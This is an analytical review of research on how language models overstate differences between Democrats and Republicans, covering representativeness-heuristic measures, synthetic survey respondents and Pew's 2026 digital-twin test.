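The guess is the Republicans' true average, shifted away from the Democrats by γ times the real gap between the parties. If Republicans average 5 and Democrats 3, the gap is 2, so the guess is 5 (correct) when γ is 0, 6 when γ is 0.5, and 7, the end of the scale, when γ is 1. A negative γ means the guess puts Republicans closer to Democrats than they are.

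If the same γ applies to Democrats, their predicted average is 3 − 2γ. The predicted gap is then (5 + 2γ) − (3 − 2γ) = 2 + 4γ, or 2 · (1 + 2γ). The real gap, whatever its size, is multiplied by 1 + 2γ, so a γ of 0.5 doubles it and a γ of 1 triples it.

The published values use only the Republican equation, though, and the Democratic one can give different results. GPT-4's errors were larger for Democrats than for Republicans, so its γ leaves out more than half of the exaggeration. The table gives Jeoung and colleagues' averages across the ten questions and, where the appendix lists values for each question, medians calculated from them.

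| Who placed the parties | Average γ | Standard deviation across questions | Median γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 0.44 | 1.16 | 0.12 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.59 | 2.19 | – |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 0.76 | 1.75 | – |
| Llama2-70b | 0.86 | 1.74 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 0.86 | 1.35 |
| Gemini | 1.66 | 1.03 | 1.48 |

All six models have a higher average γ than the human guessers. But γ is the error divided by the real gap between the parties, so it becomes very large when the gap is small. On women's roles, Republicans and Democrats are only 0.27 points apart. Survey respondents placed Republicans 0.9 points too far right there, which gives a γ of more than 3. The same error on health insurance, where the gap is 1.8, would give about 0.5. Without the women's roles question, the human average falls from 0.44 to 0.13, while GPT-4's rises to 1.0 because it placed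 Republicans almost perfectly on that question.

The large standard deviations have the same cause. They show how much γ varies from question to question, and for survey respondents, Llama2-70b, Llama3-8b and Qwen2.5-72b the variation is larger than the average itself. With only ten questions, none of those four averages is clearly different from zero. The averages for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini are. (Ten questions chosen by researchers aren't a random sample of political issues, so this is a rough guide at best.)

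The table doesn't show that Llama3-8b exaggerates more than people do, because the averages of 0.59 and 0.44 are indistinguishable when the values vary this much. The evidence that GPT-4 exaggerates more than people do is stronger and doesn't depend on the averages. GPT-4 had a higher γ than the survey respondents on nine of the ten questions, all but the one on women's roles. The gaps in plain scale points are even stronger evidence, because a small denominator can't distort them.

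### Moral foundations

The researchers repeated the exercise with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 30 questions about what people consider when they judge right and wrong, grouped into harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The benchmark came from 266 Republicans and 450 Democrats who had filled in the questionnaire for an earlier study. That study didn't collect guesses about the parties in a usable form, so this part compares the models with real partisans but not with people's guesses about them.

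The models exaggerated less here. Average γ ranged from 0.02 for Llama2-70b to 0.90 for Qwen2.5-72b, with GPT-4 at 0.60. Most models overstated how much Republicans care about loyalty and authority, which are more typical of Republicans, but were nearly accurate on harm and purity.

Llama3-8b, by contrast, understated how much Republicans care about authority, loyalty and purity, with an average γ of −0.33. The standard deviation was 2.18, so the negative average is weak evidence of a general tendency to make Republicans too moderate. The result does show that a model can exaggerate on one questionnaire and understate on another.

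### A second test that adds little

Jeoung and colleagues then tried to connect the errors to representativeness more directly:

predicted R = actual R + ε · (P − 1)

P is the share of Republicans who chose either of the two most representative answers, divided by the share of Democrats who did. If 40% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats chose them, P is 2.5. A model that placed Republicans 0.9 points too far right would then have an ε of 0.9 / 1.5, or 0.6. The equation for Democrats is similar but has a minus sign, so a positive ε means the model placed them too far left.

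On the election questions, all six models had a positive average ε for Democrats. For Republicans, the main results give negative averages for Llama2-70b (−0.84) and GPT-4 (−0.08), which would mean that these two models made Republicans slightly too moderate. But in the appendix, Jeoung and colleagues list a positive ε for GPT-4 on all ten questions, meaning it placed Republicans too far right on each, so the −0.08 is probably a mistake. The appendix values for Llama2-70b also average above zero. Llama3-8b has the same average (0.59) and standard deviation (2.19) for Republicans in both tests, which may be a copying error.

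Even with correct numbers, the test could provide little evidence for the heuristic. It divides the same errors as γ by a different quantity, P − 1. Because P − 1 is always positive, any model that places Republicans too far right gets a positive ε, whatever the cause. The errors would support the heuristic only if they were larger on questions where P is larger.

### Does training make it worse?

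Jeoung and colleagues compared the base version of Llama2-70b with the chat version, which Meta had trained further on human feedback (people's preferences between answers). The two gave the same answer 40% of the time. Where they differed, the base version was sometimes less extreme about Republicans, and the researchers suggest that human feedback may increase the exaggeration.

The evidence for this is thin. On women's roles, the chat version placed Republicans at 4 and the base version placed them at 2, while the true figure was 2.8. But the base version also placed both parties at 1 on aid to Black Americans, where real Republicans average 5.1. It put Democrats at 1 on health insurance, where the chat version's answer of 3 was nearly right. The base version's less extreme answers may come more from misinterpreting the question than from representing Republicans more accurately.

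### Three corrective prompts

People who realise that they are relying on a heuristic can often correct themselves. Jeoung and colleagues tried three ways of getting models to do something similar:

- The awareness prompt explained the representativeness heuristic and its connection with stereotypes before asking the question.
- The reasoning prompt asked the model to give reasons for its answer.
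- The feedback prompt showed the model its first answer, explained the heuristic and asked for a revised answer.

They measured the effect with a quantity called κ (kappa). To calculate it, they found the answer that was most representative of Republicans in the model's output, took its ratio, and divided by the share of real Republicans who gave that answer. κ is high when a model strongly associates Republicans with an answer that few of them choose. These are the averages for the election questions:

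| | No corrective prompt | Awareness | Reasoning | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70b | 83.34 | 22.17 | 22.25 | 42.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.99 | 21.66 | 19.21 | 40.90 |
| GPT-4 | 114.72 | 26.65 | 32.70 | 25.37 |
| Gemini | 45.06 | 26.89 | 23.41 | 14.15 |
| Llama3-8b | 10.84 | 16.89 | 8.53 | 12.37 |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 10.98 | 10.19 | 9.90 | 10.34 |

The same calculation on the real survey answers gives 17.76. GPT-4's result fell from more than six times that value to less than one and a half times, which looks like a large improvement from a few added sentences.

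In the paper's own table, corrective prompts sometimes raised κ, although the paper states that κ was consistently highest without one. Llama3-8b's κ rose with the awareness and feedback prompts on the election questions. On moral foundations, it rose with the reasoning and feedback prompts, and Qwen2.5-72b's rose slightly with awareness and reasoning. The averages can also hide failures on single questions. With the feedback prompt, GPT-3.5's κ on general ideology rose from 55 to 294.

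A more serious problem is that when GPT-4's answers are unanimous, κ depends on how many times the model was asked. On general ideology, GPT-4 answered 6 for Republicans all 20 times and never for Democrats. The ratio would be 20 divided by zero, so the researchers added one to every count, making it 21 divided by 1. Since 37% of real Republicans chose 6, κ is 21 / 0.37, or about 57 (the appendix gives 56.65). If GPT-4 had given the same answers but been asked only five times, the ratio would be 6 divided by 1 and κ would be about 16. That is close to the 16.18 that Jeoung and colleagues report with the awareness and reasoning prompts.

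The match appears on five of the ten questions, where GPT-4's κ fell with the reasoning prompt by a factor of almost exactly 3.5, which is 21 divided by 6. The simplest explanation is that the researchers collected 20 answers without a corrective prompt and five with one. In that case, GPT-4's average κ would have dropped from 115 to about 33 even if every answer had stayed the same. The reasoning prompt's 32.70 would then represent no improvement, and the feedback prompt's 25.37 only a modest one.

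κ also doesn't say where a model put the parties, so a lower value need not mean a narrower gap. Llama3-8b and Qwen2.5-72b had a lower κ than the real survey answers before any correction, although both had a positive γ. A convincing test of these prompts would use the same number of answers in every condition and report the average positions before and after.

### Newer models

Two studies from 2026 report broadly similar results when models answer as simulated individuals. *When Synthetic Users Fail* finds that political views account for far more of the simulated individuals' attitudes than of real people's, and *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* finds that models exaggerate the voting differences between men and women and between education groups. Neither study asks a model to place the parties, so they can't show whether the gaps from 2023 and 2024 have narrowed.

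*Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) comes closer, because it asks simulated partisans what they think of Democrats and Republicans. The researchers gave the personas briefing material and compared their answers with those of real people. Some statements named the opposing party, such as "Democrats just don't know enough" for a Republican persona, and others named the persona's own party. Excluding independents left 326 personas.

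OpenAI's GPT-5.1 got the direction wrong on statements about the opposing party and overshot on statements about the persona's own party. Gemini was close to the human result on the opposing party but got the direction wrong on the persona's own. The study concludes that GPT-5.1 relied on a stereotype of hostile partisans and Gemini on a stereotype of loyal ones, and that in both cases the stereotype overrode the briefing. The opposite patterns are good evidence that the errors depend on the model, but less clear evidence that stereotypes caused both, since stereotypes could explain an error in either direction.

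A model's portrayal of a party can be exaggerated and still be more accurate than what the party's opponents believe. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a chatbot playing a Republican gave a flawed picture of Republicans' views on green products, but it was more accurate than Democrats' beliefs because the Democrats had badly underestimated Republicans' support for such products.

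## Synthetic survey respondents answering as Democrats and Republicans

A model that puts the two parties too far apart might still answer well as one particular Democrat or Republican, especially if the persona prompt gives more than her party. Much of the early hope that it could comes from Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023), in *Out of One, Many*, who worked with GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. They wrote a short first-person backstory for each of thousands of real survey participants, had GPT-3 continue the text, and called the result a "silicon sample". GPT-3 learned from internet text, which doesn't represent the population, so they took the mix of backstories from the survey:

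P(vote) = sum over all backstories of P(vote | backstory) · P(backstory)

The survey supplies P(backstory), the share of people with each background, and the model supplies P(vote | backstory), how people with that background vote. Using the survey's shares corrects the mix of people, but the method still depends on the model portraying each kind of person accurately.

One test used a survey in which people had listed four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans. GPT-3 wrote lists for a simulated counterpart of each participant, and 2,873 evaluators then read human and synthetic lists without knowing which was which. They judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to be written by people, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers also asked GPT-3's personas how they would vote in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections, and the science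 magazine Cosmos reports that the answers closely matched those in the American National Election Studies.

Neither test was likely to detect exaggeration. People's descriptions of the other party are often stereotypes themselves, so a model that caricatures the parties could write convincing lists. Votes follow party and ideology so closely that a model can predict most of them from a persona prompt containing either. Argyle and colleagues cautioned that their results didn't mean GPT-3 could simulate a specific individual, but concluded that researchers of American politics could confidently use silicon samples to explore hypotheses before paying for human participants.

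### Warmer, colder and more alike

Bisbee et al. ran a harder test, asking ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo for feeling-thermometer ratings. They built personas from 7,530 people who answered the American National Election Studies in 2016 or 2020. Each prompt gave the year and the person's age, race, gender, marital status, education, income, ideology, party, voter registration and interest in politics. They collected 30 sets of answers for nearly every persona, more than 3.6 million ratings in all.

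The overall averages looked good. For all 11 groups that the human survey also covered, the synthetic average was within one standard deviation of the human one, and the groups came out in much the same order from coldest to warmest. (One standard deviation is a generous margin, because people's ratings vary a lot.)

Once the researchers split the answers by party and race, the synthetic averages were often 10 to 20 points away from the human ones. Synthetic Democrats felt warmer towards liberals and colder towards conservatives than real Democrats did. Synthetic Republicans were also too extreme, particularly non-Hispanic Black Republicans.

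Bisbee et al. report the gap between people's thermometer ratings of their own party and the other party for Democrats and Republicans combined. They calculated how many people a researcher would need to survey to detect that this gap had grown since 2012, when it averaged 47.4 points. The first and third rows of this table follow from the numbers they used.

| | Real partisans | Synthetic partisans |
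|---|---|---|
| Average thermometer gap | 55.2 | 59.9 |
| Standard deviation | 31.4 | 16.1 |
| Gap divided by standard deviation | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| People needed for an 80% chance of detecting the growth | 129 | 16 |

The synthetic gap is only about 9% too wide, but the spread is half what it should be. By this measure, ChatGPT's main error was making members of the same party too alike. The larger differences of 10 to 20 points presumably come more from ratings of liberals and conservatives than from ratings of the parties. A researcher who used the synthetic data to plan a survey, as Argyle and colleagues had suggested, would recruit 16 people when she needed 129.

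Relationships between personal characteristics and ratings were even less reliable. Bisbee et al. used regression to estimate how each characteristic relates to warmth towards each group, holding the other characteristics constant. In 48% of cases, the synthetic estimate differed significantly from the human one, and in about a third of those it had the opposite sign. Party generally predicted warmth more strongly in the synthetic data than in the human data.

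### The same prompt three months later

*Supporting Information for Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) describes a first run from April 2023 that used a simpler prompt. In that run, the gap between feelings towards Democrats and Republicans appeared to be about 6.5 times as large among synthetic respondents as among real ones, a much more dramatic result than in the later version of the research.

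That can't be true of the average gap, because real partisans already had a gap of about 55 points and the thermometer allows at most 100. The figure seems to be an average of ratios calculated separately for each person, and a few people can greatly inflate such an average. For example, someone who rates the parties at 50 and 52 has a gap of 2. If her synthetic counterpart has a gap of 40, her ratio is 20. Bisbee and colleagues warn that their ratios are sensitive to small denominators.

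The exaggeration also shrank when the researchers ran the same prompt again in July, after OpenAI had updated the model. On the line they fitted to the two sets of ratings, a 10 in April corresponds to about 27 in July and a 90 to about 87, so an 80-point difference shrinks to 60. They therefore moved the claim about exaggerated polarization out of the main paper, although some exaggeration remained in every later version that addressed the persona as "you".

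These simpler prompts specified only party, age, race, gender, education and income. Within each party, the April and July ratings were almost uncorrelated, so which synthetic Democrats were warmer in April had almost no bearing on which were warmer in July. Even the little diversity that the model produced within each party may not have represented stable differences between kinds of people.

Changing the prompt from second to first person removed most of the exaggeration. A reviewer had pointed out that people overestimate how extreme others are, and that a model told "You are a registered Democrat" might do the same. Bisbee and colleagues therefore tried "I am a registered Democrat". Synthetic partisans' ratings of the opposing ideological group were no longer too cold, but ratings of every group except liberals and Muslims became less accurate. The improvement is weak evidence that the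 model had learned false polarization from people, because a prompt that makes answers less accurate in general could also make them less partisan.

### Thirty policy questions

The thermometer results don't show whether synthetic partisans also hold exaggerated views on policy. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, tested this with 30 questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey of Americans. The questions ask about support for specific policies on abortion, guns, health care, immigration, the environment and trade. The 17,673 respondents include 7,701 Democrats and 4,804 Republicans. The paper is a draft with several empty sections, but its tables cover about 30 models, from commercial ones to some small enough to run on a laptop.

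Most models predicted about two-thirds to 72% of individual answers correctly. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, did best with 72.1%, and the smaller of the two versions of IBM's Granite 4 that they tested did worst with 60.5%. Such percentages are hard to judge on their own, because on a lopsided question anyone can score well by always choosing the more popular answer. Shor and colleagues therefore also report the proportionate reduction in error:

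PRE = (E₁ − E₂) / E₁

E₁ is the number of mistakes made by always guessing the majority answer, and E₂ is the number the model makes. A PRE of 0 means the model does no better than this guess, and 1 means it makes no mistakes. Claude 3 Haiku's PRE was 0.35, so it made about a third fewer mistakes than the majority guess.

Models can get many individuals wrong and still get the totals right if their mistakes cancel out. The table shows how far the synthetic share supporting a policy was from the real share, in percentage points. Each figure is the median over the 30 questions.

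| | Individual answers correct | Error, everyone | Error, Democrats | Error, independents | Error, Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.9% | 8.9 | 10.4 | 11.2 | 29.2 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 70.1% | 10.4 | 8.4 | 14.7 | 24.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 70.5% | 9.7 | 10.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 72.1% | 8.4 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 23.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 71.0% | 6.5 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 30.0 |
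| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.6% | 6.7 | 11.8 | 15.2 | 24.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | 6.7 | 20.0 | 13.6 | 33.3 |

Every model in the draft, including those not shown here, made larger errors for Republicans than for Democrats. Gemini 3 Flash had the second-highest error for both Democrats and Republicans, but its error for the whole population was among the lowest, so a pollster who checked only national support for each policy would have thought it one of the best models.

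The errors also tend to exaggerate the distance between the parties. Shor and colleagues used a statistical model to convert each human or synthetic respondent's 30 answers into a position on a single left-right scale. By this measure, 26 of 27 language models overstated polarization. The typical excess was 120% for small models and more than 260% for the large and commercial ones. The draft doesn't define these percentages, so they are safer to use for ranking the models than as exact amounts.

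The models with more accurate individual answers polarize the parties more. A model that answers partly at random blurs the difference between the parties, which offsets some of its exaggeration. The only model that understated polarization, the small Granite model, also had the worst individual accuracy. A low polarization score therefore doesn't prove that a model portrays partisans accurately.

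### Did newer models do better?

Shor and colleagues saw too little improvement over time to suggest that these problems will soon disappear. In OpenAI's commercial series, individual accuracy rose by less than one percentage point between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5 mini. The error for Republicans fell by a third, but the error for independents nearly doubled. Google's newer model did worse than its predecessor on both parties.

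Newer models' confidence ratings weren't necessarily better at identifying their mistakes. Each model rated its confidence in every answer. Google's Gemma 3 12B gave high confidence ratings to only a third of its answers, and 83% of those were correct. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.1 Fast gave high ratings to 89% of theirs, so restricting the analysis to those answers raised their accuracy by only one or two points.

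Most of these models are small or inexpensive, even those from leading companies. The draft is therefore good evidence of what a researcher on a tight budget would get, but it doesn't test the strongest models of 2026.

### Black Republicans

Supporters of synthetic respondents often suggest using them for groups that are hard to survey. Shor and colleagues say that accuracy deteriorates substantially for less common groups, and give Black Republicans as an example. Their figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo are less clear, with an average error of 26.9 points for the 121 Black Republicans in the survey, slightly lower than the 29.5 points for all Republicans.

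The score that the draft labels "majority" did get worse. It seems to be the share of questions on which the model put the majority on the correct side, and it was 80% for all Republicans but 50% for Black Republicans, no better than chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo might have given Black Republicans standard Republican views without reflecting what is distinctive about them. Black Republicans might also be more evenly divided, in which case an error of the same size would put the majority on the wrong side more often. With only 121 people, the survey's own percentages can easily be off by several points too.

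The figures for Black Democrats are easier to interpret because the survey included 1,682 of them. The average error was 20.8 points for Black Democrats and 16.5 for white Democrats. This is some evidence that the model portrays Black partisans less accurately, but the difference is smaller than the one between Democrats and Republicans.

### Party does most of the work

Shor and colleagues used regression to find out which characteristics in the persona prompt the models relied on. They predicted people's policy views from those characteristics, once with the real answers and once with the synthetic ones. Party is a good predictor of real opinions, so a model should use it, but the models gave it far too much weight on all the issues and used other characteristics much less accurately.

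Bisbee et al. came to a similar conclusion by removing parts of the persona prompt they gave ChatGPT. The average error stayed almost the same when they removed age, race, gender, marital status, education and income, and kept only the political information. With only the demographic information, errors rose sharply for ratings of the parties, liberals, conservatives, Muslims, and gays and lesbians.

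This helps explain a discouraging result in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested two small open models on 31 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of values and beliefs, using only its respondents in the United States. Each model answered every question with and without a description of the respondent.

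| | Correct without a persona | Correct with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.1% | 39.8% |

Random guessing would have got 27.3% right. The personas made no significant difference overall for either model. Results hardly changed on most questions but changed a lot on a few, and the largest shifts tended to be in groups with few respondents.

The personas covered gender, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity, but not party or ideology. The experiment therefore did not directly test simulated partisans, and because it used only two small models, it can't show that demographic personas never help. Still, it fits the findings from Bisbee et al. quite well. Demographic details alone may change the answers too little, whereas a party label changes them so much that the person's other traits can have little effect.

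### How good predictions erase dissenters

Many partisans are cross-pressured, meaning their party pulls them one way on an issue while their religion, job or experience pulls them the other. A model can produce no respondents like these and still predict most partisans' answers correctly.

Suppose 75 of 100 Democrats and 25 of 100 Republicans support a policy. One simulation has every Democrat support it and every Republican oppose it. Another has the right number of supporters in each party but picks them at random, because it cannot predict which respondents disagree with their party's majority.

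| | Real people | Party-line simulation | Random-dissent simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support among Democrats | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Support among Republicans | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Partisan gap in points | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Support among everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Individuals predicted correctly | – | 75% | 62.5% on average |
| Dissenters predicted correctly | – | 0% | 25% on average |

Choosing between the two simulations by individual accuracy would favor the party-line simulation, even though it doubles the gap between the parties and eliminates all 50 dissenters. It also gets national support exactly right. The random-dissent simulation matches both parties exactly as groups, but its individual accuracy is 12.5 points lower and its PRE is 0.25, half that of the party-line simulation.

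A party-line simulation leaves out more dissenters as the survey adds questions. If 100 Democrats split 75 to 25 on each of three unrelated issues, about 42 take the party's side on all three (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75), and the other 58 disagree with the party at least once. The simulation leaves out all 58 dissenters, so it also exaggerates ideological consistency. If the same people tend to dissent on each issue, it leaves out fewer than 58, but never fewer than 25.

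A researcher can detect this by reporting accuracy separately for people who disagree with their party, along with the share of dissenters in the real and synthetic data. Preventing it is harder, because the persona prompt has to contain something that distinguishes the 25 dissenting Democrats from the other 75. A digital twin, built from one person's earlier answers, is more likely to contain that information than a prompt with a party label and a few demographic facts.

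## Pew Research Center's 2026 test of digital twins

Most earlier synthetic respondents were based on little more than a party label and a few demographic facts. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, published in September 2026, reports a test of digital twins with much richer profiles. The twins answered nearly 300 questions that the people they modeled had recently answered. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for all three surveys and also used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for one of them. The results below are for Opus 4.6 unless stated otherwise.

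### How the researchers built the twins

The human answers came from the American Trends Panel, a nationally representative panel of randomly selected US adults. The researchers made twins of 6,700 people who took a survey in January 2026, 3,398 who took one in March and 4,981 who took one in April. (The January survey had 8,512 participants, but running Opus 4.6 for all of them would have cost too much.)

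According to Pew Research Center, each twin's profile included the person's age, race, education, income, county, religious attendance, party and ideology, and whether and how they voted in 2022 and 2024. It also included 71 of the person's answers to a November 2025 survey that Pew Research Center (2026) used to sort the public into nine political groups. Some of these answers were about general outlook, such as whether most people can be trusted, and others were about specific policies, such as whether to consider cutting Social Security benefits for future retirees.

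The researchers then had GPT-5.1 play a social scientist and write an "expert reflection" on each profile, listing things the person's answers suggested but didn't state. In one reflection, the model inferred that a person probably came across a wide range of news sources because she was young, had a degree and used the internet heavily. The reflections may help the model notice patterns, but they also add guesses based on group membership to a profile meant to describe an individual.

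Each twin answered one question at a time, and the researchers added each answer to the prompt so that later answers could be consistent with it. Each twin got the same version of the survey as its human counterpart, in the same language and with the questions and answer options in the same order.

The researchers started running the twins the day after the March and April surveys ended. They had used the January survey to test different setups, which could have made the twins seem more accurate on that survey than on a new one. There's little sign of this, since the average error was 11.3 points in January and 11.2 in April.

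### Errors within each party

The table shows how many percentage points the twins' figures were from the human figures. Unless stated otherwise, "Republicans" and "Democrats" in these results each include people who lean towards the party.

| | January | March | April | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 11.3 | 14.7 | 11.2 | 12.4 |
| Republicans | 15.1 | 16.6 | 16.4 | 16.1 |
| Democrats | 12.2 | 16.7 | 11.9 | 13.6 |

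An average error of 12 points could turn a 56% majority into a 44% minority. The average error was more than 15 points on about 28% of questions. According to Pew Research Center, earlier studies had found that models represent Republican views less accurately than Democratic ones. This was also true in Pew's test in January and April, but in March the errors for the two parties were almost identical.

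These averages don't show whether the twins were too extreme, because an estimate that is 10 points too high counts the same as one that is 10 points too low. But the errors for the two parties average about 15 points, while the error for all adults is 12.4. Some of the errors must therefore have gone in opposite directions and cancelled out. The cancellation is fairly small, so the twins can't have pushed the parties in opposite directions by large amounts on most questions. (They could still have widened many gaps by getting just one party wrong.)

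Smith (2026) reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to portray some answers as nearly universal. For example, 95% of synthetic Republicans had a favourable view of Israel, compared with 58% of real ones, and 86% of synthetic Democrats thought billionaires were bad for the country, compared with 45% of real ones. The second error is worse in one way, because it turned a view that most Democrats didn't express into a near-consensus.

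Republicans' views of Israel also differed by age, and the digital twins missed this split even though the model was given each twin's age. Jewish Insider's *Israel at new low in favorability* (2026) reports from the same March survey that 57% of Republicans under 50 had a negative view of Israel, while nearly three in four older Republicans had a favourable one. Since 58% of all Republicans had a favourable view, these figures imply that roughly half were under 50. Even if every synthetic Republican without a favourable view of Israel was under 50, they would make up only about a tenth of that age group.

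### Was the model just out of date?

The twins exaggerated the partisan gap in approval of Trump by 15 points in January 2026 and 16 in April. Pew Research Center had asked real people the same question several times since Trump returned to office, so it's possible to check whether the twins' answers would have been right earlier.

| | Republicans who approve | Democrats who approve | Gap in points |
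|---|---|---|---|
| Real, early 2025 | 84% | 10% | 74 |
| Real, April 2025 | 75% | 7% | 68 |
| Real, June 2025 | 80% | 7% | 73 |
| Real, August 2025 | 74% | 6% | 68 |
| Real, October 2025 | 78% | 6% | 72 |
| Real, January 2026 | 72% | 6% | 66 |
| Twins, January 2026 | 88% | 7% | 81 |
| Real, April 2026 | 69% | 5% | 64 |
| Twins, April 2026 | 88% | 8% | 80 |

A model that had learned the early 2025 figures perfectly and nothing since would have given a gap of 74 points. That would account for 8 of the 15 excess points in January and 10 of the 16 in April. The remaining 6 or 7 points need another explanation, because none of these surveys found a gap as wide as the twins' or Republican approval as high as 88%. The model may also have drawn on Trump's first term, which the table doesn't cover.

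Outdated information clearly caused some of the twins' error. Approval among all real adults fell from 37% in January to 34% in April, while the twins' figure was 46% both times. The real figure was last about that high in February 2025, when it was 47%.

The twins also overstated approval of Trump among people who had voted for him in 2024. In January, 84% of these voters approved of his performance, compared with 99% of their twins. The twins' profiles recorded how each person had voted, and the model seems to have treated a vote for Trump as near-certain evidence of approval more than a year later. A more up-to-date model would have data showing that some of his voters had become disillusioned, but it would still have to predict which ones.

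The best evidence against outdated information as a general explanation for the twins' errors comes from more than 120 questions that had appeared in earlier surveys. If outdated information were the main problem, the twins should have done worst on questions where opinion had changed most. Their average error on the repeated questions was 12 points, the same as for the full set, regardless of how much opinion had changed.

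The comparison with GPT-5.1 supports the same conclusion. Pew Research Center's *Different models get different questions correct* lists the January questions on which at least one model had an average error of 5 points or less, including approval of Trump. Opus 4.6 was 9 points off, so the accurate model was presumably GPT-5.1. It came out earlier and is unlikely to have had more recent information. But 97% of GPT-5.1's simulated Trump voters approved of him, 13 points too many, so it made much the same mistake despite its accurate national figure.

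### A war and two questions about immigration officers

The war between the United States, Israel and Iran began on 28 February 2026, so the model's training data probably contained nothing about it. The table compares partisan gaps on four questions about the war with the gaps on Trump's approval and two questions about immigration enforcement.

| | Real gap | Twins' gap |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of Trump's performance (April) | 64 | 80 |
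| Approve of the strikes against Iran | 58 | 84 |
| Are confident that Trump can make good decisions on Iran | 59 | 85 |
| Think the US is doing enough to prevent civilian casualties | 46 | 84 |
| Think the conflict will make Iranians worse off | 39 | 81 |
| Find it acceptable for people to film immigration officers | 28 | 27 |
| Find it acceptable for immigration officers to cover their faces | 56 | 34 |

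On the first five questions, the real gaps range from 39 to 64 points, but the twins' gaps are all between 80 and 85. The model seems to have treated each question as one about Trump or his war and split the parties almost completely, largely regardless of the details. Real partisans' answers depended more on the specific question. For example, only 56% of Democrats thought the war would make Iranians worse off, compared with 94% of their twins.

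Part of this may come from how rarely the twins answer "not sure." Pew Research Center found that when an opinion question offered that answer, real people chose it 16% of the time and twins only 4%, even though the instructions said that it was realistic not to know about some topics. Leaving out unsure people can widen a partisan gap even if everyone else's answers stay the same. For example, if 60% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans say the war will make Iranians worse off, and 30% of each party aren't sure, the gap is 40 points. Without the unsure people, the figures become 86% and 29%, and the gap grows to 57 points.

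The twins made different errors on the questions about immigration officers. They overstated acceptance of filming officers by 11 points among Democrats and 12 among Republicans, so they got the gap between the parties almost exactly right. On face coverings, they made the parties too similar. Among real Republicans, 67% found it acceptable for officers to hide their identities, compared with 35% of synthetic ones. Synthetic Democrats were also less accepting than real ones (1% compared with 11%), but the real figure was already too low to fall as far.

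This large error runs in the opposite direction from the exaggeration on Trump and Iran, and outdated information is a plausible cause. Officers' face coverings became controversial during immigration raids in the winter of 2025–26. A model without information about the controversy might have assumed a general dislike of masked officers, which Republicans may have shared until the masks became associated with Trump's policies. Outdated information can therefore make the predicted gap between the parties too narrow when an issue has recently become partisan, or too wide when a party's supporters have recently lost enthusiasm, but it doesn't explain why a model would exaggerate consistently.

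(GPT-5.1 was probably the model that came within 5 points on face coverings nationally, since Opus 4.6 was 21 points off. So this error wasn't inevitable either.)

### Uniform answers in the middle of the scale

The twins were often much more uniform than real people without being more extreme. Pew Research Center found that 47% of the questions had at least one answer that no twin chose. This never happened with the human respondents.

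Many of the missing answers were at the ends of scales. As on the question of whether Trump keeps his promises, the twins tended to choose middle options when describing his character. None of them chose "very well" for how well "honest" or "mentally sharp" described him, while between a tenth and a quarter of real adults chose it for traits like these. On abortion, the twins nearly matched the overall split, with 62% choosing legal in all or most cases, compared with 60% of real adults. But only 13% of twins chose one of the two absolute positions (legal in all cases or illegal in all cases), compared with 34% of real adults.

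Sometimes this uniformity reduces the distance between the parties. Every twin said that "stands up for what he believes in" described Trump very or fairly well, so synthetic Democrats and Republicans could differ only on which of those two answers they chose. Among real adults, 35% said the phrase didn't describe him well, and most of them were presumably Democrats. On another question, 92% of twins said that Iran's influence in the world had stayed the same, compared with 33% of real adults. If the parties are about equal in size, at least 84% of each party's twins gave that answer, so the partisan gap was at most about 16 points.

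The twins' answers were also less diverse than real adults' on questions unrelated to politics, so the problem is broader than partisan stereotyping. For example, 98% of the twins said they had trouble falling asleep either some days or rarely, while 30% of real adults gave one of the other answers.

The twins didn't always avoid the ends of scales. When they rated 13 national problems, they were more likely than real people to call most of them "very big", so it would be wrong to describe Opus 4.6 as simply moderate.

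A preference for mild answers can even exaggerate the partisan gap when a question has only two options. Suppose every synthetic Republican slightly approves of Trump. If they can only choose "approve" or "disapprove", they all count as approving, and the party looks unanimous. A follow-up question about how strongly they approve would show that none of them approves strongly.

Something close to this happened with the twins of Trump voters. In the table's last two rows, approving very strongly counts as 2 points, approving not so strongly as 1, and disapproving as −1 or −2. The values for real voters are ranges because it is not known how strongly the remaining 16% disapproved.

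| Trump voters, January 2026 | Real people | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve very strongly | 65% | 46% | 88% |
| Approve not so strongly | 19% | 53% | 9% |
| Approve in total | 84% | 99% | 97% |
| Average position | 1.2 to 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Average distance from the middle | 1.7 to 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

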